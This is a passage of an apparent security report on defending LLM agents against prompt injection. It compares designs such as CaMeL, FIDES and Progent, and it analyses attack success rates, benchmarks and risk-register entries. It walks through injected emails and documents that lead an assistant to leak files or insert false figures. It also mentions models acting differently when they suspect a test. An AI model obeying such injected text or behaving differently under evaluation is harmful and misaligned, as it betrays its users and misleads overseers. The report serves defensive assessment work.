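### Attacks that follow the plan

CaMeL doesn't stop an attack that only changes what the user reads. The stranger could write that the supplier has changed banks and give a new account number. The summary would repeat this, and the user might pay the next invoice into the stranger's account. All three lines of the first program would run as intended, with correct labels and no breach of policy. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such attacks from its goals.

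A developer could reduce this risk by summarising each message separately and using the labels to show the user which statements came from outside. The user would still have to decide whether to believe those statements, as with an ordinary email.

CaMeL can also leak information about a secret indirectly, without sending the labelled value itself. If a program opens a public web page only when a secret file contains a certain word, whoever runs the page learns something about the file. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks of this general type against their own system, one of which relied on errors that an attacker can trigger. These leaks probably matter less to a company than losing a whole contract.

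### When the next step depends on the email

For some requests, the model can't write the whole program in advance. If the user says "deal with the requests in my inbox", the right actions depend on what the messages contain. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that can handle some of these requests.

Each label in FIDES has two parts. One records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists the people who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

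```
(T, {Ann, Ben, Cara}) ⊔ (U, {Ben, Cara, Dev}) = (U, {Ben, Cara})
```

FIDES stores untrusted text in variables, as in the dual LLM pattern. The planning model can open a variable, but everything it does from then on carries the label "untrusted". Two rules then apply to its tool calls:

- An action with real consequences requires a trusted context.
- A message may go only to people who are permitted to read all the data in it.

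A developer can require an action to satisfy both rules or allow it if it satisfies either. If the mail assistant obeyed the stranger's email and sent the stranger the contract, it would break both rules, because the decision would come from an untrusted context and the stranger isn't one of the contract's permitted readers. The second rule alone would keep the contract inside the company, but the stranger could still get the assistant to send nonsense to a colleague.

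FIDES also lets the planning model learn something from an email without reading it. Suppose the user wants the assistant to check for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the email and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planning model asks the quarantined model to put the date, time and participants into a new variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. A stranger who sends the email can make the yes-or-no answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. The company has to decide that such a small influence is acceptable, and the stranger can still invent a meeting.

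Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Twin Agent*. One agent explores untrusted material and another takes the privileged actions, with only short hints passing between them. The researchers measured how usefulness and attack success change with the length of the hints. They report that the design prevented injections on two benchmarks while completing more tasks than an undefended agent. However, a short hint is a weaker barrier than a yes-or-no answer, because a few words can be enough for an instruction.

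Another difficulty is that labels spread. In a long session, nearly everything the model writes could have been influenced by something untrusted, so a strict system blocks harmless actions or asks the user about them. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to limit this in *RTBAS*. Before each step, a *screener* estimates which parts of the session are relevant, and the software hides the rest from the model, so only the labels on the remaining parts carry over. The screener is either a second language model or a small network trained on measurements of how strongly parts of the text influence an output. If the resulting tool call breaks a rule, the user has to confirm it.

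A mistake by the screener should usually make the user's task fail rather than let an attack through, because text that the software has hidden can't affect the next step. But if the screener is a language model, the stranger's email it reads might influence which of the user's own words it keeps. So Narisetty and colleagues describe this part of RTBAS as partly heuristic.

### Labels have to start out right

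All of these checks depend on data being labelled correctly when it comes in. Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. In the deployed form of FIDES, data with a missing label counts as trusted. A stranger's text also becomes trusted when a user pastes it into a request.

Two papers from November 2026 address how to keep track of authority during a session. *Conflux* aims to prevent privilege escalation with what it calls principal contexts, and *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* covers what happens when software condenses an agent's long history to save space. Condensing could easily go wrong in a mail assistant. If the software combined the user's request and the stranger's email into one note and dropped the labels, the note would look like the assistant's own reliable memory.

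### Policies written for each request

Besides labels, a system can base its decisions on a policy generated for each request, as in Conseca, a 2025 design that Narisetty and colleagues include in their comparison. The part of the system that writes the policy receives only trusted context, such as the user's own words, and ordinary code enforces the policy. For "Summarise the new messages", a sensible policy would allow reading mail and nothing else, which is the narrow reading of least privilege (AC-6).

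The policy is the weak point, because a vague request such as "sort out the supplier's questions" could justify one that permits both searching files and sending mail. The attack in the stranger's email would then succeed. Narisetty and colleagues give no figures for how many tasks fail because of Conseca.

Progent, also from 2025, checks the name and arguments of every tool call against rules that a language model writes. A company can put Progent's proxy in front of an existing assistant without changing the assistant's internals, whereas it would have to rebuild the assistant to use CaMeL. But Progent doesn't record where an argument came from, so although it can restrict mail to certain addresses, it can't distinguish an address that the user typed from the same address in a stranger's email.

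### Rules about dangerous combinations

A company can also avoid labels and generated policies by limiting which capabilities any one agent combines. Willison calls access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and external communication a "lethal trifecta", because an attacker needs all three to steal data. The mail assistant has all three, since it opens company files, reads strangers' messages and sends mail.

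Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the theft. The assistant could read only internal mail, lose access to company files, or write drafts for the user to send. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a similar rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". An assessor can check a rule like this from a list of tools, which is much easier than reading an interpreter's source code.

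The trifecta covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete files, for example, needs no outside communication. A separate rule in Willison's 2023 post covers that case by barring a model exposed to untrusted text from any action that could be abused. Tools that can send data out are also easy to miss. EchoLeak got data out of an assistant that couldn't send mail by using image loading, which a list of the assistant's tools might not have mentioned.

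Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published a broader set of design patterns in 2025, with ten case studies ranging from simple assistants to software engineering agents. Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* quotes their main conclusion, that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while they depend on current language models. The patterns therefore restrict each agent to a narrower set of tasks, so an assessor would start by asking what a product needs to be able to do rather than how well it resists injection.

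### Lost tasks

Researchers have tested most of these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an agent without defences, and none succeeded with the two rules in force. When they kept the variables but turned off the rules, 21 succeeded, because the model could still open a variable and continue.

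Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were guaranteed to be correct. Their result of zero therefore shows that the enforcement works when the labels are correct, but it doesn't show that a company would label its own data as accurately.

Agents completed far fewer tasks with these defences. Averaged over the four environments, the undefended agent completed about 84 per cent of the tasks, FIDES about 50 per cent, and a simpler agent with the same kind of rules but no variables about 42 per cent. FIDES did better with o1, a model trained to reason at length, which handled the variables better. Many of the failures were by design, since some banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

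| Design | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as reported by Narisetty and colleagues | AgentDojo, o3 | None of the kinds it was designed to stop | 77% under attack, against 84% undefended |
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | None with rules in force | About 50% without attacks, against 84% undefended |
| RTBAS (Zhong and colleagues) | AgentDojo | None that broke its policy | About 2% fewer under attack |

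The rows come from different models and set-ups, so they can't be used to rank the designs. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. Narisetty and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a later benchmark with more realistic tasks, on which Progent and CaMeL had problems assigning policies and the defences sometimes blocked too much.

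Someone also has to write and update the policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this limitation, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits he finds such policies hard to think through. A company with a dozen tools and hundreds of kinds of document could easily write a rule that is too loose, and the interpreter would enforce it as written.

### Asking the user

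When a check fails, most of these designs ask the user for approval, which brings back approval fatigue. Even experts make mistakes when tired. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem favours information flow control. Many commercial agents already ask before every consequential action because their developers don't trust the model. An agent that uses information flow labels needs to ask only when an action would break a rule. Earlier evaluations missed this benefit because they compared a defended agent that could never ask for help with an undefended one that could act without limit.

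They therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and how many tasks it finished without any. They also built a new agent, PRUDENTIA, on top of FIDES. PRUDENTIA's planning model receives the rules and the current labels, so it can look for a way to finish a task without breaking them. With the model o3-mini, the results were:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks finished with no approval |
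|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and rules only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA blocked every attack in a second benchmark, WASP, without requesting any approvals. This was an easy test because the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the agent to act on what a stranger has written.

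PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to *endorse* a whole piece of untrusted text instead of approving each action. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Endorsement is risky for the support ticket that contains requests for both a password reset and a list of all customers, because the software then treats both requests as trusted. Approving each action separately is tedious, but it gives the engineer a chance to refuse the request for the customer list.

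Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their experiments that a person would refuse any harmful request. They leave the design of the approval screens to future work, but suggest that the screens show the data's labels and origin. For the mail assistant, "Send the supplier contract to an address found in an outside email?" would be a much better question than "Allow this action?"

### A test by an attacker who knows the defence

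Defences inside the model also looked strong on fixed sets of attacks before adaptive attacks broke them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that designs outside the model have also mostly been tested on fixed attacks. In June 2026, they reported an adaptive test of Progent on part of AgentDojo, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

One attack on Progent targeted the only part that relies on a language model. This part can widen Progent's rules while an agent works, based on what the tools return. The attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the policy-writing model to permit it.

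| Condition | Average attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think its gentler wording probably made the agent less likely to obey. The result is therefore partly evidence of a weak attack. The test covered eight user tasks in each of three environments, and in one of these no attack succeeded even without a defence. Progent's developers had found similarly low success rates, about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent, when they attacked it themselves using GPT-4o.

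The evidence is encouraging but thin, and Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach, but they are candid about the limits of their test. They think the most important attack to test next is one that uses only actions the policy allows, which a better gate would not stop.

These designs should hold up better than a detector because an attacker can't make CaMeL's interpreter ignore a label just by wording a prompt cleverly. The attacker has to find a bug in its code, an overly permissive policy, a wrong label or a careless user. All four happen, but a company can look for the first three before an attack and fix them permanently.

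### The controls these designs implement

The designers mostly cite the older research behind SP 800-53's controls and not the control numbers, so the matches below are approximate.

| Design | Closest controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM | AC-6 for the model without tools, AC-4 for the controller | An attacker can supply a value, such as an address |
| CaMeL | AC-16 for labels, AC-4 for policies, AC-25 for the interpreter | Loose policies, indirect leaks |
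| FIDES and PRUDENTIA | The same, with human review under AC-4(9) | Missing labels, careless endorsement |
| RTBAS | AC-16, AC-4 and AC-4(9), but AC-25 only in part | A language model helps to decide which labels apply |
| Conseca and Progent | AC-3 and AC-6, applied to each request | A policy that permits too much |
| Combination rules | AC-6, with SC-7 for outside communication | An overlooked route out, or damage that needs none |

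*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) is an exception because it directly cites SP 800-53 controls AC-5, on separation of duties, and AU-9, on protecting audit records. AC-5 fits a design like Twin Agent quite well, because companies have long prevented the person who requests a payment from also approving it.

Privilege separation lets an assessor describe most of the attack in the catalogue's terms. In the original mail assistant, the file store and mail server approve every step, and an assessor has nowhere to record what went wrong. In an assistant built like CaMeL, the company can write an AC-4 policy that forbids sending a contract to an address taken from outside mail. An assessor can test the policy without writing an injection, by giving the interpreter a dummy address labelled "outside" and checking that it stops the message.

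A failure would also be easier to classify. If the interpreter failed to copy a label from `messages` to `address`, that would be an ordinary bug in the code, and fixing it would work however the next attacker phrased the email. Such a fix is much closer to the fixes for SQL injection than anything available for a model that reads everything in one sequence.

This lends support to the view that the existing categories suffice. Narisetty and colleagues describe the new designs as cases of least privilege, reference monitoring and the Biba integrity policy, which all date from the 1970s. But the controls fit only after someone has redesigned the assistant to suit them, and the two most important, AC-16 and AC-25, aren't in any baseline. The catalogue also doesn't cover the false bank details in the summary, which the user could still read even if every control in the table worked perfectly.

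### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is also approaching agents' authority through identity. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked the public which controls help prevent direct and indirect prompt injection, which ones limit the damage afterwards, and how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

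NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, which draws on those comments, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person it works for. Many people instead let an agent use their password or account. NIST also recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and warns against relying too heavily on human approval.

This would improve the mail assistant in two ways. The logs would record that the assistant sent the contract on the user's behalf, not that the user sent it, which matters to anyone who might otherwise be blamed. A credential issued for one request could also be limited to reading mail, so the file store would reject the search. The second improvement depends on how the company issues credentials, because a credential that allowed reading files and sending mail would still work during the attack.

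Identity standards offer little on the stranger's role, because the stranger never logs in. The most relevant part of the concept paper is a proposal to track where prompts and input data come from and to use this information in decisions about an agent's actions. This proposal is close to the labels in CaMeL and FIDES, but so far it is an area of interest and not a specification. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

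The project's initial scope also leaves out both agents from untrusted outside sources and *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software looks up documents and adds them to a model's prompt. Copilot was doing much the same when it retrieved the EchoLeak email alongside internal files. A company could follow the eventual guidance closely and know which agent opened each file, yet have no record of whose email prompted the agent to open it.

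## Testing a control and recording the remaining risk

Whether or not the company rebuilds its mail assistant, an assessor has to check the safeguards, and someone has to record what could still go wrong. A model's resistance to injected instructions is harder to assess than a rule in ordinary code, which is usually quick to check, because resistance is a rate that depends on who does the testing.

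### Satisfied or other than satisfied

SP 800-53A, a companion volume to the catalogue, describes how to assess its controls (NIST, 2022). NIST intends the procedures to verify that a control is in place, meets its stated objective and achieves the desired security outcome. Each procedure turns a control into *determination statements*, specific claims that an assessor can check by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff or running tests. The assessor must judge each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", as The Art of Service's *Assessment Objectives and Determination Statements* explains. "Other than satisfied" also covers cases where the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide.

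This works well for the testable version of AC-6, which makes the tools for searching files and sending messages unavailable while the assistant summarises mail. If a test call to either tool gets through, the finding is "other than satisfied" and a developer can fix the bug.

An assessor can't prove the statement "The assistant does not act on instructions in outside mail" by sending 300 emails that the assistant ignores. A single email that it obeys disproves the statement, and with enough time an assessor will probably find one, so the finding will be "other than satisfied" for almost any product. A manager couldn't tell from that finding whether the assistant obeys one email in five or one in ten thousand.

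The company could write a number into the statement, as it would fill in a blank in SP 800-53. For example, the statement could say that at most 1 per cent of the emails in a given test succeed. But it would then cover only the company's own test, and the company could satisfy it with an easy one. CA-8, the control on penetration testing, doesn't help much because it requires the organisation to carry out tests at a frequency it chooses, so a company can meet the control and do badly on every test.

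SP 800-53A allows for differences in the quality of evidence. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on the standard, describes *depth* and *coverage* as attributes of an assessment method that affect how much assurance it provides. For prompt injection, coverage would include the number and variety of the test emails, and depth would include how much the testers knew about the defence and how long they worked on it. A finding of "satisfied" doesn't include these details, so the assessor should record them next to it.

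### What 300 failed attacks can establish

Suppose an assessor sends the assistant 300 injected emails and it obeys none of them. If each email independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01
```

A true success rate above 1 per cent would therefore have produced at least one success in more than 95 per cent of such tests. This 1 per cent bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result, and the true rate could be much lower. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound.

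One per cent sounds small, but an attacker can send more than one email. At 1 per cent per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

```
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

Ruling out this much risk by testing alone takes a lot of trials:

| Independent trials, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
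|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1% |

A program can run 30,000 trials, but it would have to produce 30,000 emails that differ in ways that matter. Sending 30 different emails ten times each may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, for which the upper bound is about 10 per cent.

### Why attackers don't match the formula

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The results for Claude Opus 4.5, also reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show that this assumption can be far from true. A single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would have succeeded about 38 per cent of the time in ten attempts and 99 per cent in a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. This is probably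 because some cases need only a few attempts, while others resist nearly all of them. An average over both overstates how much repeated attempts help against the hard cases.

Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from each attempt, making later ones more likely to succeed.

The larger problem is that the 1 per cent bound applies only to emails like the 300 in the test, in the proportions the assessor chose. An attacker searches for an email that works rather than drawing one at random from that collection. It may be of a type the assessor never thought of, and the attacker can then send it to everybody. Even a perfect score on 30,000 trials wouldn't rule out such an email. This is why adaptive attacks could break defences that had looked nearly perfect on fixed test sets.

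### AgentDojo and NIST's hijacking tests

Researchers at ETH Zurich created AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the results on privilege separation. Each test case runs in one of four simulated environments and pairs a legitimate *user task* with a malicious *injection task*. The agent starts on the user task and encounters the injection in the data it reads. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. As Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* explains, the benchmark measures usefulness as well as resistance, since an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked.

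An attack success rate of 5 per cent on AgentDojo therefore means that the agent completed the attacker's task in 5 per cent of these pairings, with the attack wording that the tester used. The rate doesn't measure the chance that a company will lose a file. An attack also counts as failed when the agent tries to obey but can't work out how to finish the malicious task, so a more capable model could get a worse score without being any more likely to obey.

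In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to examine how such tests can give misleading results. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. CAISI fixed bugs in the benchmark's scenarios and added more serious injection tasks, including running a program from an untrusted address and sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.

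Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments without being adapted, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target company.

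CAISI also looked at five injection tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but rates varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious script often succeeded and could lead to almost any other attack, while stealing files rarely succeeded but would do great damage. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 per cent. If every task had a 57 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, the average would have been almost 100 per cent, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

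The model is now two years old, so its 81 per cent figure shouldn't go into a risk assessment, but the method is still good. An assessor of the mail assistant should develop attacks on one set of requests, test them on another, and report the results for stealing a contract separately from those for sending a harmless note.

A later competition tested whether newer models could withstand many attackers at once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and each model failed at least once. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and capability alone did not explain the differences. Attacks that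 worked on a robust model often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. An attacker who can't practise on the company's assistant may therefore do nearly as well by practising on a more robust model.

### Injection rates in system cards

Model developers publish test results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a release. An assessor can start from these results, provided the card includes how many attempts the attacker had and which safeguards (extra layers around the model, such as a detector) were running.

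| Model | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 1 | 17.8% | Not available |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding agent (2026) | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

These figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by VentureBeat. The attacker in the Opus 4.8 tests was an adaptive tool from the security company Gray Swan. The rates for Opus 4.8 differed by about a factor of ten between types of agent, with a browser agent doing far worse than a coding agent before safeguards. A mail assistant doesn't exactly match either type, so assuming the lower rate would be too optimistic.

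OpenAI's figures are more recent but less detailed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, after an update in August 2026, indirect attacks on the GPT-5.6 models succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts for Sol, 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports rates of resistance to indirect injection of 97.13 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, but gives neither the number of attempts nor the safeguards.

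Those scores correspond to failure rates of 2.87 and 4.20 per cent. Sol improved and Luna got worse if the tests were the same, but they may not have been, because OpenAI produces the attacks with an automated system that it can also improve. A single rate is also not enough to work out what would happen after 100 attempts. The independence formula gives GPT-6 Sol a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once, but the same formula's estimate for Opus 4.5 was far too high.

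Newer models are already in use. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its "most robust model to date" on an external benchmark for indirect injection. That is encouraging, but an assessor can't tell from a ranking against older models how often an attack works. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. If a product has moved to one of these models, its assessor needs the attack success rate for that model, so figures from October may already be out of date.

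A model's name doesn't fully identify the system under test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The record should therefore include the configuration as well as the name.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs inside the model that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic didn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour. The audits concerned alignment in general rather than prompt injection. But a simulated office with invented colleagues is fairly easy to recognise as a test, and if a model is more careful there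 than in a real mailbox, the measured rate will be too low. 鲍 reports a related problem from the GPT-6 results, in which OpenAI found that its models sometimes mistook obstacles in alignment tests for prompt injections.

A company should therefore test its own assistant as well as reading the card. The developer's rate applies to a model with the developer's tools and prompts, and the company will have changed both.

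### A risk register entry for the mail assistant

A *risk register* is the list in which an organisation records its known risks, what it is doing about them and who is responsible. It has room for the detail that SAFE-AI's residual risk column lacks.

The table shows two possible entries, with invented test results. One is for the original assistant. The other is for a version whose software withholds the file-search and sending tools while the model handles a request to summarise mail. The software also blocks links and images in the summaries because they could carry data out.

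| Field | Original assistant | Restricted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | CWE-441, with CWE-1427 as a contributing cause | CWE-1427 |
| Controls that prevent the loss of a file | None | AC-6, applied to each request: satisfied |
| Controls met while the attack proceeds | AC-3, SC-7 and AU-3 | The same, for a misleading summary |
| Measures that only lower the rate | The model's training and an injection filter | The same |
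| Results on a fixed set | 0 of 300 different emails led to a file being sent | 9 of 300 produced a false summary |
| Results with an adaptive attacker | 4 working emails after 40 hours, by a tester who knew the filter | 11 working emails after 40 hours, for false summaries |
| Worst reachable action | Any file the user can open goes to any address | The user pays an invoice into a stranger's account |
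| Retest after | A change to the model, prompt, filter or tools, or a new published attack | The same, plus any change to the code that selects tools |
| Decision | Refused by the director responsible for contracts | Accepted by the finance director, if staff phone to confirm new bank details |

An attacker needs only one working email, so the original assistant's score of 0 out of 300 would be falsely reassuring without the line below it. The entry has to include the *attack budget* (here 40 hours and knowledge of the filter), because a tester with an afternoon and no information might have found nothing.

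For the restricted assistant, the assessor does not need a rate for file theft, having confirmed that the two tools are unavailable. The rate for false summaries still matters because no control in the entry prevents them.

The worst reachable action also determines who should accept the risk. A developer can explain the risk but usually has no authority to put the company's contracts at risk. The vendor has even less authority, and also has an interest in what is decided. Once the assistant can no longer send files, the most serious remaining loss is a payment, so the person responsible for payments should decide.

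The assessor should retest after a model update, even if the vendor describes it as an improvement. MITRE gives the same advice in CWE-1427. Training can make a model better at resisting one type of attack and worse at resisting another, and a provider may replace a rented model without changing the product's name. The rule that withholds tools doesn't depend on the model, so the assessor can repeat the quick check on the rule and spend most of the time on the false summaries.

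### Uses to refuse

A risk register needs "refused" as a possible decision, since some risks are too large to accept even at the lowest attack success rate a model can achieve. David C of the NCSC advises against using a language model in such cases. He also tells buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

A company can refuse one use of a product and still keep the product for other uses. The company in the example refuses an assistant that can read strangers' mail and send out contracts on its own, but keeps one that writes summaries. It might also refuse to let any assistant change a supplier's bank details based on an email. A manager can make these decisions from the worst reachable action alone, before anyone has measured an injection rate.

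A manager may find this too strict, because employees also fall for phishing and the company still gives them access to contracts. If the assistant obeys 1 per cent of injected emails and staff fall for 5 per cent of phishing emails, giving the assistant some of the staff's email work looks like an improvement.

The comparison is reasonable for a single email, but less so for a whole company. Employees differ from each other, and one who is suspicious may warn the rest. Every copy of the assistant runs on the same model, so an email that works on one copy will probably work on many others on the same morning. But the company can put the same restrictions on every copy at once, which it can't do with employees. If the worst action the assistant could take is mild or easy to reverse, the manager's argument is good.

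### Injected text in the assessment itself

Companies increasingly use language models to prepare assessment paperwork, including control mappings like the ones Voicu studied. These models read documents from vendors and other outsiders, so the assessment has the same weakness as the mail assistant.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested this on industrial compliance documents. They gave five models six tasks, such as summarising the hazards in a chemical safety data sheet, extracting a supplier's offer, writing a quality-control report and classifying goods for customs. They made up five source documents for each task and hid instructions inside the document or added them at the end of the prompt. The instructions told the model to do one of five things:

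- replace part of its original instructions
- leave out required information
- put false information in place of true information
- break the required format
- reveal information that should have stayed out of the result

A program searched the outputs for known signs that the model had complied. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 succeeded, or 65.1 per cent. Instructions inside the source document, the closest match to indirect injection, succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 73.2 per cent for those at the end of the prompt.

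| Model | Average success rate | Success rate for false information |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% | Above 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% | Above 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% | Above 83% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% | 45% |

The overall rate is a poor guide to current products, because three of the models are small and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The paper is also inconsistent in places. It lists the Claude model as Sonnet 4.6 but reports results for Sonnet 5, and it describes three versions of each instruction although its totals fit two.

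The results for false information are more worrying, since even the most resistant model failed in nearly half of those attempts. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction resembles normal work. The model only has to correct a figure, not abandon its task, and real documents often contain corrections. The stranger's polite email poses the same difficulty.

The study didn't include security assessments, but they could be attacked in a similar way. Suppose an assessor uses a model to summarise a vendor's evidence, and one page includes a claim that an earlier finding on AC-6 was a mistake and should read "satisfied". If the model copies this correction, the report will contain a false determination that looks like all the others. The vendor has an obvious motive and writes most of the documents. Taking tools away from the model wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't for the AI system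 that reviews advertisements.

Detection isn't enough on its own either. In one case, Claude noticed an instruction to change a quoted price to one cent, ignored it and used the real price of $11,040. In another, it warned that a document contained a confidential reference number that looked out of place, but printed the number in the warning.

Watson and colleagues recommend checking the output against several sources and having people review it carefully. In an SP 800-53A assessment, the assessor should base important determinations on tests they have run themselves. A model can still summarise the vendor's manual, but the assessor should confirm that the sending tool is unavailable by trying to call it.
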